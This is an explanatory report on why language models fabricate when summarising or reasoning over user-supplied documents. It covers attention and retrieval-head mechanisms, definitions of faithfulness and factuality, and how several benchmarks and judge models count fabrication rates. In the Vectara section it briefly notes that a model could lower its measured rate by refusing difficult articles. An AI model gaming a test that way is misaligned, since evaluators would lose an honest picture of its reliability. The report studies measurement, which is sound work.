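# Why language models produce confident fabrications when asked to synthesise material the user supplies

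## What are the two ways of answering, and what counts as a fabrication in each?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use it to answer questions and to work through their own documents, such as a contract or a folder of research papers. Models sometimes state things that are false, or that have no basis in the documents, in the same fluent and confident prose as their correct statements. This is usually called hallucination, but critics object that the word suggests a perceiving mind, and researchers use it for several different failures. This report instead uses "fabrication" to mean a statement that the model presents as fact but that lacks support. What counts as support depends on the kind of request.

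A direct question asks for a fact, with no documents attached and no web search. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user can also supply material (text, data, images or video) and ask the model to do something with it. Synthesis is any such task in which the model selects, condenses or combines parts of the material, or draws inferences from it.

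### How a model produces an answer

A language model uses the same process to answer both kinds of request. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how the trained model scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, samples from the likely tokens, adds the chosen one to the text, and repeats. No step in this loop checks the finished sentence against a reference work or the document the user attached.

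Whatever the model retains in its weights from training is its stored knowledge. A good deal of it seems to sit in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers all the way through the network. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes such a layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is a list of numbers that stands for the text so far, K is a table of learned "keys", V is a table of learned "values", and f is a simple non-linear function. The layer compares x with every key and adds up the matching values, each in proportion to the strength of its match. A text that begins "The capital of France is" might match keys whose values raise the score of "Paris". Later experiments in which researchers probed and edited these layers point the same way, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sums them up as strong evidence that the layers are "a locus of factual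 storage".

The context is everything the model can read while it answers: the instructions, the supplied material and its own output so far. The model uses the context through its attention layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, and a head fetches information from earlier tokens and adds it to the model's representation of the current one. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, "bank" alone might suggest a financial institution, but nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" shift it towards a riverbank. Some heads do something close to copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which favour B after A if B followed A earlier in the context. An induction head takes this pattern from the context rather than from what followed A in the training data.

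In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that carry facts from a document into an answer. They planted an unrelated sentence in a long text, saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and then asked the model about it. They gave each head a retrieval score, which was the share of the planted sentence's tokens that the model copied while the head's attention was strongest on that same token. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model fluently answered that the best thing to do was visit the Golden Gate Bridge. With only some of them off, it mentioned the sandwich but not the park. Switching off random other heads did much less harm. On tests where the model answered straight away, presumably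 from stored knowledge, switching off the retrieval heads made hardly any difference.

Newer models show the same dependence. In *HeadMem* (2026), switching off 16 such heads cut a Llama model's score on a long-text retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4. Switching off random sets of 16 heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3. The heads worked largely by matching words in the question, and they missed evidence that shared no words with the question.

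These experiments deliberately damaged fairly small open models, so they cannot establish how often the fetching fails in ordinary use. They do show that when it fails, the model keeps writing, and its weights supply the facts as well as the grammar and phrasing.

### Two yardsticks

Readers can check the answer to a direct question only against the world. When the user supplies material, readers can also check the answer against that material, and the two checks can disagree. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage in which water has a smell. A model that answers "water is odorless" is correct but contradicts the passage. Researchers commonly call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. A statement is grounded if the supplied material supports it, whether or not it is true.

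The four combinations appear below. The Ebola example comes from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the Google example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), and the London example from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020).

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the material** | An article dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. The summary gives 2019. | A document dates Google's founding to 2001, when the right year is 1998. The answer gives 2001. |
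| **Not supported by the material** | An article on a London mayoral race never gives the year of the election. The summary adds, correctly, that it is 2016. | An article dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2019. The summary gives 2021. |

The fabrications are in the right-hand column for a direct question and in the bottom row for supplied material. With supplied material, the answer "2001" is not a fabrication, because the model accurately repeated the document's mistake.

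People disagree about whether a true statement counts as a fabrication when the source doesn't support it. Maynez and colleagues defended such additions on the grounds that a good human summary also draws on background knowledge. But when human annotators checked the systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, they found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the outside information was wrong. These percentages are a poor guide to current models, because the systems were tiny by present standards and were, in effect, trained to add information. They had learned from opening sentences by BBC journalists, who often included true facts that the rest of the article left out.

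Bao and colleagues handled the problem with a separate label, "benign", for additions that world knowledge or common sense supports and that a reader would accept. In their set of difficult summaries, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained a plainly unwanted fabrication, which ranked the model fourth of ten. Counting the doubtful and benign cases as well raised the figure to 84% and moved the model to seventh.

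A true addition can still reasonably count as a fabrication when the task is synthesis. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract will assume that every statement in the summary comes from the contract. If one comes from the model's stored knowledge, the reader can't tell, and can't check it against the contract.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring all of this under one formula. Every definition, they argue, assumes a reference world W (whatever counts as true), a view V (the part of it that the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source wins when two disagree). An output hallucinates if it contains at least one claim c for which

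T(x, c) = false

where x is the input and T is the truth function that W and P fix between them. Their opening example shows why P is needed. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. With the passage as the reference, the reply is an error. With the world as the reference, it is correct.

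The formula is useful because it requires test designers to declare the reference. It is also more lenient than it looks, because T can return true, false or "unknown", and only false counts as a fabrication. An addition that the document neither supports nor contradicts may therefore not be counted.

### Contradictions, additions and two confusing labels

An unsupported statement can contradict the material, as the year 2021 does in the Ebola example, or add to it, as the year 2016 does in the London example. The standard labels for these are "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, but the labels have changed meaning, and several meanings are in use at once.

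| | "Intrinsic" | "Extrinsic" | A true addition to the document is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misuses the document's own content | brings in content from outside the document | extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | contradicts the source | goes beyond what the source can confirm or refute | extrinsic |
| Bao and colleagues | contradicts the passage | has no support in the passage and is untrue | neither (it is "benign") |
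| Bang and colleagues (*HalluLens*) | contradicts the input or lacks support in it | is inconsistent with the training data | intrinsic |
| Kalai and colleagues | contradicts the prompt | contradicts the training data or reality | neither |

The older summarisation usage, in the first two rows, was not entirely consistent. One summary that Maynez and colleagues examined called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned both Khan and the office, but did not establish that he had held it. Maynez and colleagues classed the error as intrinsic because the system had built it from terms in the article. It looks extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' test, because the article neither confirms nor rules out the claim.

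*HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2022 survey, broke more sharply with the old definitions, which assumed a source text. A chatbot that answers from memory has no source text, so other researchers had taken "the source" to mean established facts about the world. Bang and colleagues objected that this merges two problems. They define a hallucination as an inconsistency with something the model had access to, either the input (intrinsic) or the training data (extrinsic). They treat factuality, meaning correctness by some outside authority, separately. A model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training has therefore made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Their practical reason for the split is that the remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but doesn't add to its knowledge.

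An unsupported addition to a summary was the standard example of an extrinsic hallucination in 2022, but HalluLens classes it as intrinsic. In practice, the HalluLens distinction matches almost exactly the one between direct questions and supplied material. Its three new extrinsic tests prompt the model for short facts, long answers and information about things that do not exist, all without documents. For intrinsic errors, Bang and colleagues point to existing benchmarks that supply a text.

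The taxonomy's main weakness is that it relies on training data, which outsiders mostly cannot inspect. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. An answer that conflicts with Wikipedia is usually also false, so for short factual questions their test comes close to checking whether the answer is true. For direct questions, truth is a better standard than consistency with the training data, because it is what the person asking cares about.

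Both usages are still current. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (October 2025) uses the older meaning, while *The Map of Misbelief* (November 2025) uses the newer one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods". The terms "contradiction" and "addition" avoid this problem.

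### A ladder of tasks

Requests about supplied material can be ordered by how much work it takes to get from the supplied text to the answer. From least to most, the tasks are copying a passage, locating a fact, summarising a document, aggregating across several documents, and inferring something that no document states. Suppose a company sells a kettle called the Halden, and a user supplies three short memos.

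- Sales, 3 October: "We sold 4,200 Halden kettles in the third quarter, against 3,900 in the second."
- Finance, 10 October: "Third-quarter Halden sales were 3,850 units, net of returns."
- Warehouse, 17 October: "We shipped 4,450 Halden kettles in the third quarter."

| Rung | Request | Grounded answer | Plausible fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Repeat the sales memo word for word. | The memo, exactly. | "…against 3,800 in the second." |
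| Locate | What is the finance figure? | 3,850. | 4,200. |
| Summarise | Sum up the finance memo. | Sales were 3,850 after returns. | Sales were 3,850 after an unusually high number of returns. |
| Aggregate | What do the memos report for the third quarter? | Three different counts: 4,200 sold, 3,850 net of returns, 4,450 shipped. | All three departments put sales at about 4,200. |
| Infer | Why do the sales and finance figures differ? | Perhaps because of returns, but the memos leave open whether the sales figure includes them. | Customers returned 350 kettles in the quarter. |

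A reader can mark these answers against the memos without knowing how many kettles the company really sold. The fabrications at the copy, locate and aggregate rungs contradict a memo, and those at the summarise and infer rungs add to one. The figure of 350 returned kettles is correct arithmetic on two genuine figures (4,200 minus 3,850), reads like analysis, and may even be true. But it rests on an assumption about the sales figure that no memo confirms, and the answer presents it as fact. It is also harder to catch than the altered 3,800, which a search tool can find, because the reader has to reread the memos and work out what follows from them.

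Some evidence suggests that the rungs are distinct operations, not just points on a scale of length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, retrieved four planted strings correctly in all 30 trials at every length up to 28,000 tokens. It found the most common words in a text, which requires counts from the whole text, in 27 of 30 trials at 28,000 tokens. Its success at following a value through six dependent updates fell from 30 of 30 trials at 2,000 tokens to 10 of 30 at 28,000. The many models in *LongBench Pro* (2026) averaged above 80 for retrieving information and about 58 for aggregating it by meaning.

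The gap is smaller in stronger models, but it remains. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right every time when the answer depended on one piece of evidence in a million characters, and 93% of the time when it had to combine several. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gives separate scores for extraction from one document, aggregation ("How many contracts expire this quarter?") and fabrication. This is sensible because a model can lose marks for accuracy without inventing anything, for example by leaving out one memo or admitting that it cannot reconcile the figures.

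Language models can make mistakes even when copying text they have been given. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models of four to eight billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models tended either to substitute a plausible but wrong token partway through or to continue past the end of the passage. These errors clustered where the source token scored barely above, or just below, the highest-scoring alternative. Copying is still next-token prediction, so a model can choose the wrong token when the scores are close.

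In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to copy many deliberately repetitive strings that were well within their context limits, with accuracy often far below 50% on the longer ones. Their explanation is that a model finds its place by matching nearby text, much as an induction head does, and so loses its place when many passages look alike. Ordinary prose rarely repeats itself that much, though a long column of similar readings can. Models that handle advanced mathematics can therefore still fail at copying, the simplest task on the ladder, so a simpler task does not guarantee fewer errors.

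The open questions are whether a model's error rate is higher for synthesis than for direct questions, and whether it keeps rising from one rung to the next. Published rates disagree. Supplied material should help because the model no longer has to recall the fact, which is where it failed on the birthday question. But the material also gives the model more ways to fail, because even a true statement is now an error if the document doesn't support it.

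## How are the two error rates measured, and can they be compared?

Researchers measure fabrication in summaries with one family of tests and fabrication in direct answers with another. They report both results as percentages, often called "hallucination rates". But they count different things and divide by different totals in each family, so a reader has to convert the percentages before comparing them.

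### A test with supplied material

Since 2023, Vectara has run a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they fabricate when summarising an article. The company also sells tools that detect and correct such errors, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

In the test, the model receives an article and instructions to summarise it concisely and factually in no more than a fifth of its length. The instructions include "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge", and they give a fixed refusal sentence for the model to use if the text is unreadable or too thin to summarise. A detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a fabrication. Vectara divides the number of failed summaries by the number of summaries the model wrote.

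That calculation excludes refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining to summarise difficult articles. Vectara also publishes an "answer rate" so that readers can spot this, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

The choice of articles has a large effect on the result. The first version of the leaderboard used about 1,000 short articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives their median length as about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top, and Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Rates rose sharply on the new set, where Gemini 3 Pro,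 a leading model at the time, fabricated in 13.6% of its summaries.

Vectara classed 3,792 of the new articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a journalist's first-person account of panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a passage from a chip manual explaining how the state of certain pins at reset determines the device's boot order. The models had consistently higher error rates on the high-complexity articles. Vectara also divided the articles into ten groups by length, and error rates generally rose with length.

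The trend with length is harder to interpret than the one with complexity. Summary length is capped at a fraction of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries, which have more statements that could contain mistakes. The models might be making more mistakes per statement on long articles, or just writing more statements.

### Two tests of direct questions

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. One question, for instance, asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. It had too many possible answers until the agent specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current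 version, 1.1, has 3,000, and its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

The model sees one question at a time, with no documents and no search tool. The instructions ask for the answer alone and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model then compares the response with a reference answer and chooses one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

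| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a reliable source | Not attempted |

With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the test yields three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

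The net score, originally called the "Omniscience Index", counts an abstention as zero and a wrong answer as minus one. When the test first appeared, in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, instead cleaned up an existing test, OpenAI's SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced that test with 4,326 short questions, but 119 of them asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and some of the reference answers were wrong. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, checked conflicting sources and ended with 1,000 questions. They grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of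 all questions answered correctly (A) and the share of attempted questions answered correctly (G).

F1 = 2AG / (A + G)

Under the revised marking rules, only the part of a response that answers the question affects the grade. When asked who governed Assam between February and May 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa but gave an end date a year later than the one in the question. The answer counts as correct despite the date. A detector that checks a summary, however, can fail the whole text for one wrong date anywhere in it.

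### One claim or twenty

A direct question produces one answer and one mark. A summary also gets one mark, but it may contain dozens of claims. Suppose that each claim has a probability p of being a fabrication and that the claims are independent of one another. One claim is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the summary fails is therefore

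F = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gets 0.5% of its claims wrong (p) and writes 20 claims per summary (n), 9.5% of its summaries will contain at least one error (F). At 50 claims per summary, F rises to 22%. Two models with the same error rate per claim can therefore get very different leaderboard scores because one writes longer summaries. Vectara reports the average number of words per summary, which gives a rough idea of n.

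Errors cluster, so treating them as independent is only an approximation. A confusing article can cause several errors at once. For example, some passages in Vectara's older set merged information about two unrelated people in the same profession, and a model that treats them as one person may make errors in every later sentence about either. A model's earlier output also influences what it writes next, so one mistake can lead to others.

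Clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer summaries. If nine articles in ten cause no errors and each claim about the tenth has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average is still 0.5% per claim, but F falls from 9.5% to 6.4%. If the 20 claims in a summary were either all correct or all wrong, F would be 0.5%. If no summary contained more than one error, F would reach its maximum of 10%, close to the 9.5% for independent errors.

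The same limits apply when someone estimates a per-claim rate from a published summary rate. If 9.5% of summaries fail and each contains 20 claims, the average fabrication rate per claim is at least 0.48% and at most 9.5%. The formula gives 0.5%, near the bottom of that range, so it understates the rate if the model's errors cluster in the same summaries.

### What the rate is a share of

Vectara divides the number of failures by the number of summaries the model actually wrote. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. The second rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer, not the chance that an answer is wrong.

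Converting it to a share of all questions takes one multiplication:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model with an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8% failed to answer 38.4% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 49.8% of those, which is 19.1% of all questions. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy also gives this share. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current table, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, by the definition above, is still around 57%, because the denominator includes only the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly.

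This can make an improvement look like a decline. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 wrongly and declines 25 has a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 25 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 83%.

The published results for SimpleQA Verified show how much a model's error rate depends on the denominator. The two models below date from 2025, and the last three rows are calculated from figures given by Haas and colleagues.

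| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 55.3% | 19.2% |
| Questions attempted | 98.9% | 35.5% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Wrong answers, share of attempted questions | 44.1% | 45.9% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | 97.5% | 20.2% |

When these models answered, they were wrong at about the same rate. But Gemini gave more than twice as many wrong answers overall, and its error rate under Artificial Analysis's formula was nearly five times Claude's, because Gemini declined to answer less often.

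The share of attempted questions is the closest of the three to Vectara's rate, since both leave out refusals. It can't be calculated exactly from AA-Omniscience's accuracy and hallucination rate alone, because those figures don't separate partial answers from abstentions. In the 61.6% example, it must be between 19.1%, if there were no abstentions, and 23.7%, if there were no partial answers.

Suppose 9.5% of a model's summaries fail and its hallucination rate on direct questions is 49.8%. The second rate is about five times the first. As a share of all questions, though, its errors are 19.1%, which is twice the summary rate. If each summary contains 20 independent claims, the error rate per question is about 38 times the error rate per claim. All three ratios describe the same behaviour, and none yet accounts for marking mistakes or the difficulty of the items.

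### Errors by the judge

Marking a direct question is comparatively easy because the judge model has a short reference answer, but the marking rules still make some difference. One model put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333, when the reference answer was 8,282. The old SimpleQA rules counted that as an error, while Haas and colleagues accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Accepting such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. AA-Omniscience is strict about version numbers and marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is NumPy version 1.5.0, although few people would call that a fabrication.

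A summary has no answer key, so the judge has to search the article for support for every statement, including those that paraphrase or compress several sentences. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench to find out how well automatic detectors do this. They started with articles from Vectara's older leaderboard, each summarised by ten models, and kept the articles whose summaries five detectors disagreed on most. People then marked the unsupported passages in 750 summaries of 75 articles.

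Bao and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55%, and the best detector scored 62%. For most detectors, the most common mistake by far was passing a summary that the annotators had marked as clearly fabricated.

Those scores are low partly because the researchers chose articles that had confused a set of detectors, one of which was an open version of HHEM. On three other collections of summaries, Tamber and colleagues measured the open version's balanced accuracy at between 64% and 77%. That is well above chance, but a leaderboard could still misstate a model's true rate by a wide margin.

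Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked on FaithBench, proposed a better judge, FaithJudge. It is a general language model that receives other summaries of the same article, with human annotations, before it marks a new one. In their test, o3-mini received nine annotated summaries and judged the tenth. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, against 68.8% for the best judge without examples. However, people must first annotate several summaries of every article, which would be a lot of work for 7,700 articles.

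Even a judge this good can distort a low rate. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 clearly fabricated summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 sound ones (87%). If r is the true rate of bad summaries, s the share of bad ones caught and v the share of good ones passed, the measured rate is

m = s·r + (1 − v)(1 − r)

With FaithJudge's figures and a true rate of 5%, m comes to 16.7%, and three quarters of the flagged summaries are false alarms. The judge should do better on ordinary summaries, since FaithBench consists of disputed cases. But when a model is reliable, its good summaries far outnumber its bad ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can still account for much of the measured rate. A detector that misses most fabrications lowers the measured rate. Without the detector's error rates on the articles in question, we can't tell whether a published figure is too high or too low.

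Rankings of models are more reliable than the measured error rates themselves. If a judge errs equally often on every model's summaries, then by the equation above the models keep their order and the gaps between their measured rates shrink, here to about two thirds of their true size. But the judge may err more often on some models than on others, because models differ in how heavily they paraphrase the source.

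### Disputed labels

All these detectors are judged against human judgement, and people disagree too. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.75 for only the summaries labelled as consistent or clearly fabricated. It dropped to 0.58 when they separated out the "questionable" cases and grouped harmless additions with the consistent summaries. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, even though most of them were specialists in the subject.

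Counting borderline cases raises GPT-4o's rate on FaithBench, as it did Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rate is 40% for clearly unwanted fabrications alone, 53% with questionable cases included, and 67% with benign ones included too. FaithJudge doesn't settle whether benign cases should count. When limited to two labels, it flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition and passed the other 50.

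Vectara's instructions forbid the model to use stored knowledge, so adding a true fact from it is plainly an error. The same addition is harmless in an answer to a direct question, and it does not affect the grade under the SimpleQA Verified rules. A model that often adds background information can therefore lose marks on the test with documents for a habit that does not lower its score on the test without them.

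### Hard questions and hard articles

Test designers prefer items that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues tested the questions on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When several questions shared a source, they kept one that all three models had answered incorrectly, if there was one. Late in the process, they discarded questions that all the leading models could answer, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 58.4 to 55.6. The original SimpleQA already consisted of questions about obscure facts, such as how many games a particular basketball player played in one college season.

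Artificial Analysis also filters its questions for difficulty. It wants questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and it tests them on models from many laboratories. For version 1.1 it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell as a result. The short-question part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) draws on topics that many users have shown interest in, but it too keeps only questions that were still difficult for models.

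An error rate of 19.1% on such a test measures performance on questions selected to make models fail, so it is a poor guide to how often a model gets a country's capital or a liquid's boiling point wrong. Someone who asks mainly about well-known subjects should see far fewer errors.

Vectara made its new articles harder by choosing longer and more technical texts. This selection is milder than keeping the items that models had failed, but it still had a large effect on the published rate. The error rate will probably be lower than the leaderboard's for a user who supplies short news reports, and may be higher for one who supplies a long technical manual.

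Converting the two error rates to the same unit would not make them comparable, because the tests share no items. A model might get an obscure birthday wrong from memory but right when a document states the date, and it might be unable to recall anything from a chip manual that it can summarise, even if badly. A cleaner comparison is to ask the same model the same questions with and without a document that contains the answers, and to mark both sets of responses claim by claim. Failing that, the fairest use of the existing tests is to compare models within each one and see whether those that do well on direct questions also do well on summaries.

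## Do the same models err more on supplied material than on direct questions?

Several research groups have tested the same models on supplied material and on direct questions. Besides the presence of documents, the two tasks differ in the questions asked, the length of the answers and how they are marked. Which task produces more errors often depends on whether declining to answer counts as an error.

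### The FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, published in December 2025, reports four tests that Google researchers ran on 15 models. One of the tests, Grounding, uses supplied material, and another, Parametric, uses direct questions.

In the Grounding test, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must use nothing else. The set has 1,719 examples from fields such as finance, law and medicine (Google DeepMind, 2024). In one of them, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read the whole answer. It fails if any claim that needs support lacks it, or if the answer avoids the request. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3" fails because it is grounded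 but doesn't give the reasons.

The Parametric test has 2,104 short questions that the model answers from stored knowledge, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* and what the boiling point of triphosgene is. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response against a reference answer and records questions the model declined to answer separately.

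All figures are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the others. Grounding failures are 100 minus Grounding accuracy, and wrong direct answers are 100 minus both Parametric accuracy and the share of questions the model declined to answer. The models at the top did worst with documents relative to their direct answers.

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Parametric accuracy | Direct questions declined | Grounding failures | Wrong direct answers |
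|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 41.7 | 16.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 63.8 | 41.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 7.9 | 45.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 22.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
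| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 25.8 | 34.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 56.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 37.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 64.2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were more accurate with documents than on direct questions, the exceptions being Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, o3 and GPT-4.1. But accuracy counts "I don't know" as a failure. For example, GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of the direct questions correctly, but it declined two thirds and got only 16.4% wrong.

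If only wrong answers count, the majority reverses, with nine of the 15 models failing more often with documents. Most of the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about two points either way, and a few have three, so the differences for o4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are too small to be conclusive. Of the other 12 models, eight did clearly worse with documents and four did clearly better. Across all 15, the average rate was 44% for Grounding failures and 43% for wrong direct answers.

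If wrong answers are counted as a share of the questions each model attempted, most models again did better with documents. GPT-5 mini was wrong on about half of the questions it attempted, compared with its 41.7% failure rate with documents. Only the original four models did worse on Grounding by this count. Six models did better with documents on all three counts, though two of them did so only narrowly on one count. For the other five, the result depends on which count is used.

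The share of all questions is the most relevant of the three measures for someone who wants to know how often a model will mislead them. But nine of 15 probably overstates the case against documents, because an evasive answer fails the Grounding test without misleading anyone. The paper reports only a combined score, so readers can't separate the evasive answers from the fabrications.

### How the tests shape the result

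The suite makes models look more error-prone on direct questions than they are in ordinary use, because of how its questions were chosen. The researchers began with questions that reflected the interests of many users, picked those on the least common topics, and kept only the ones that all five open models they tested got wrong.

The Grounding requests are easier than much real work with documents. Their writers had instructions to avoid mathematics, logical reasoning, expert knowledge and questions about an author's tone or intent, so most requests involve finding facts in a single text or summarising it. The test reveals little about how well models reconcile several documents or infer something that none of them states.

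The marking has a large effect in the opposite direction. To choose the judges, the researchers compared candidate models with human ratings of 320 answers. The published scores imply that people considered 252 of these answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed 33 of the ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5 correctly failed 46 and wrongly failed 69. On average, the two judges failed 22% of the answers that people considered grounded.

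If the judges had the same error rates on the full test, they would fail 22% of a model's answers even if all of them were grounded. The lowest failure rate in the table is 25.8%, so many of the failures recorded for the best models could be false alarms. At the same error rates, the judges would fail only about 58% of answers even if every one contained a fabrication, but they failed 63.8% of o3's answers and 70.7% of o4 mini's. Either the judges were harsher on these two models' answers than on those in the trial, or many of the answers failed for evasiveness.

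An earlier version of the test used the same documents and requests with different judges. One judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught only 10 of the 68 bad answers in the trial and wrongly failed three good ones. When that version appeared, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score, 83.6%. A year later, under the new judges, none of the 15 models in the table scored above 74.2%. The models had improved in the meantime, so the stricter judges probably account for the drop, which is as large as many of the gaps between the last two columns of the table.

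Marking each answer as a whole also makes models look worse with documents, because a single unsupported claim fails a long answer. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31.0% of the Grounding requests and gave wrong answers to 22.2% of the direct questions. Assuming that passed and failed answers are about the same length, about 72% of the claims in its failed answers would have to be unsupported for its error rate per claim to be as high with documents as without. For GPT-5 mini, which has the widest gap between the two rates among the models that did worse with documents, the share would have to be 39%. A capable model is unlikely to write answers that bad very often, so all 15 models probably made fewer errors per claim with documents.

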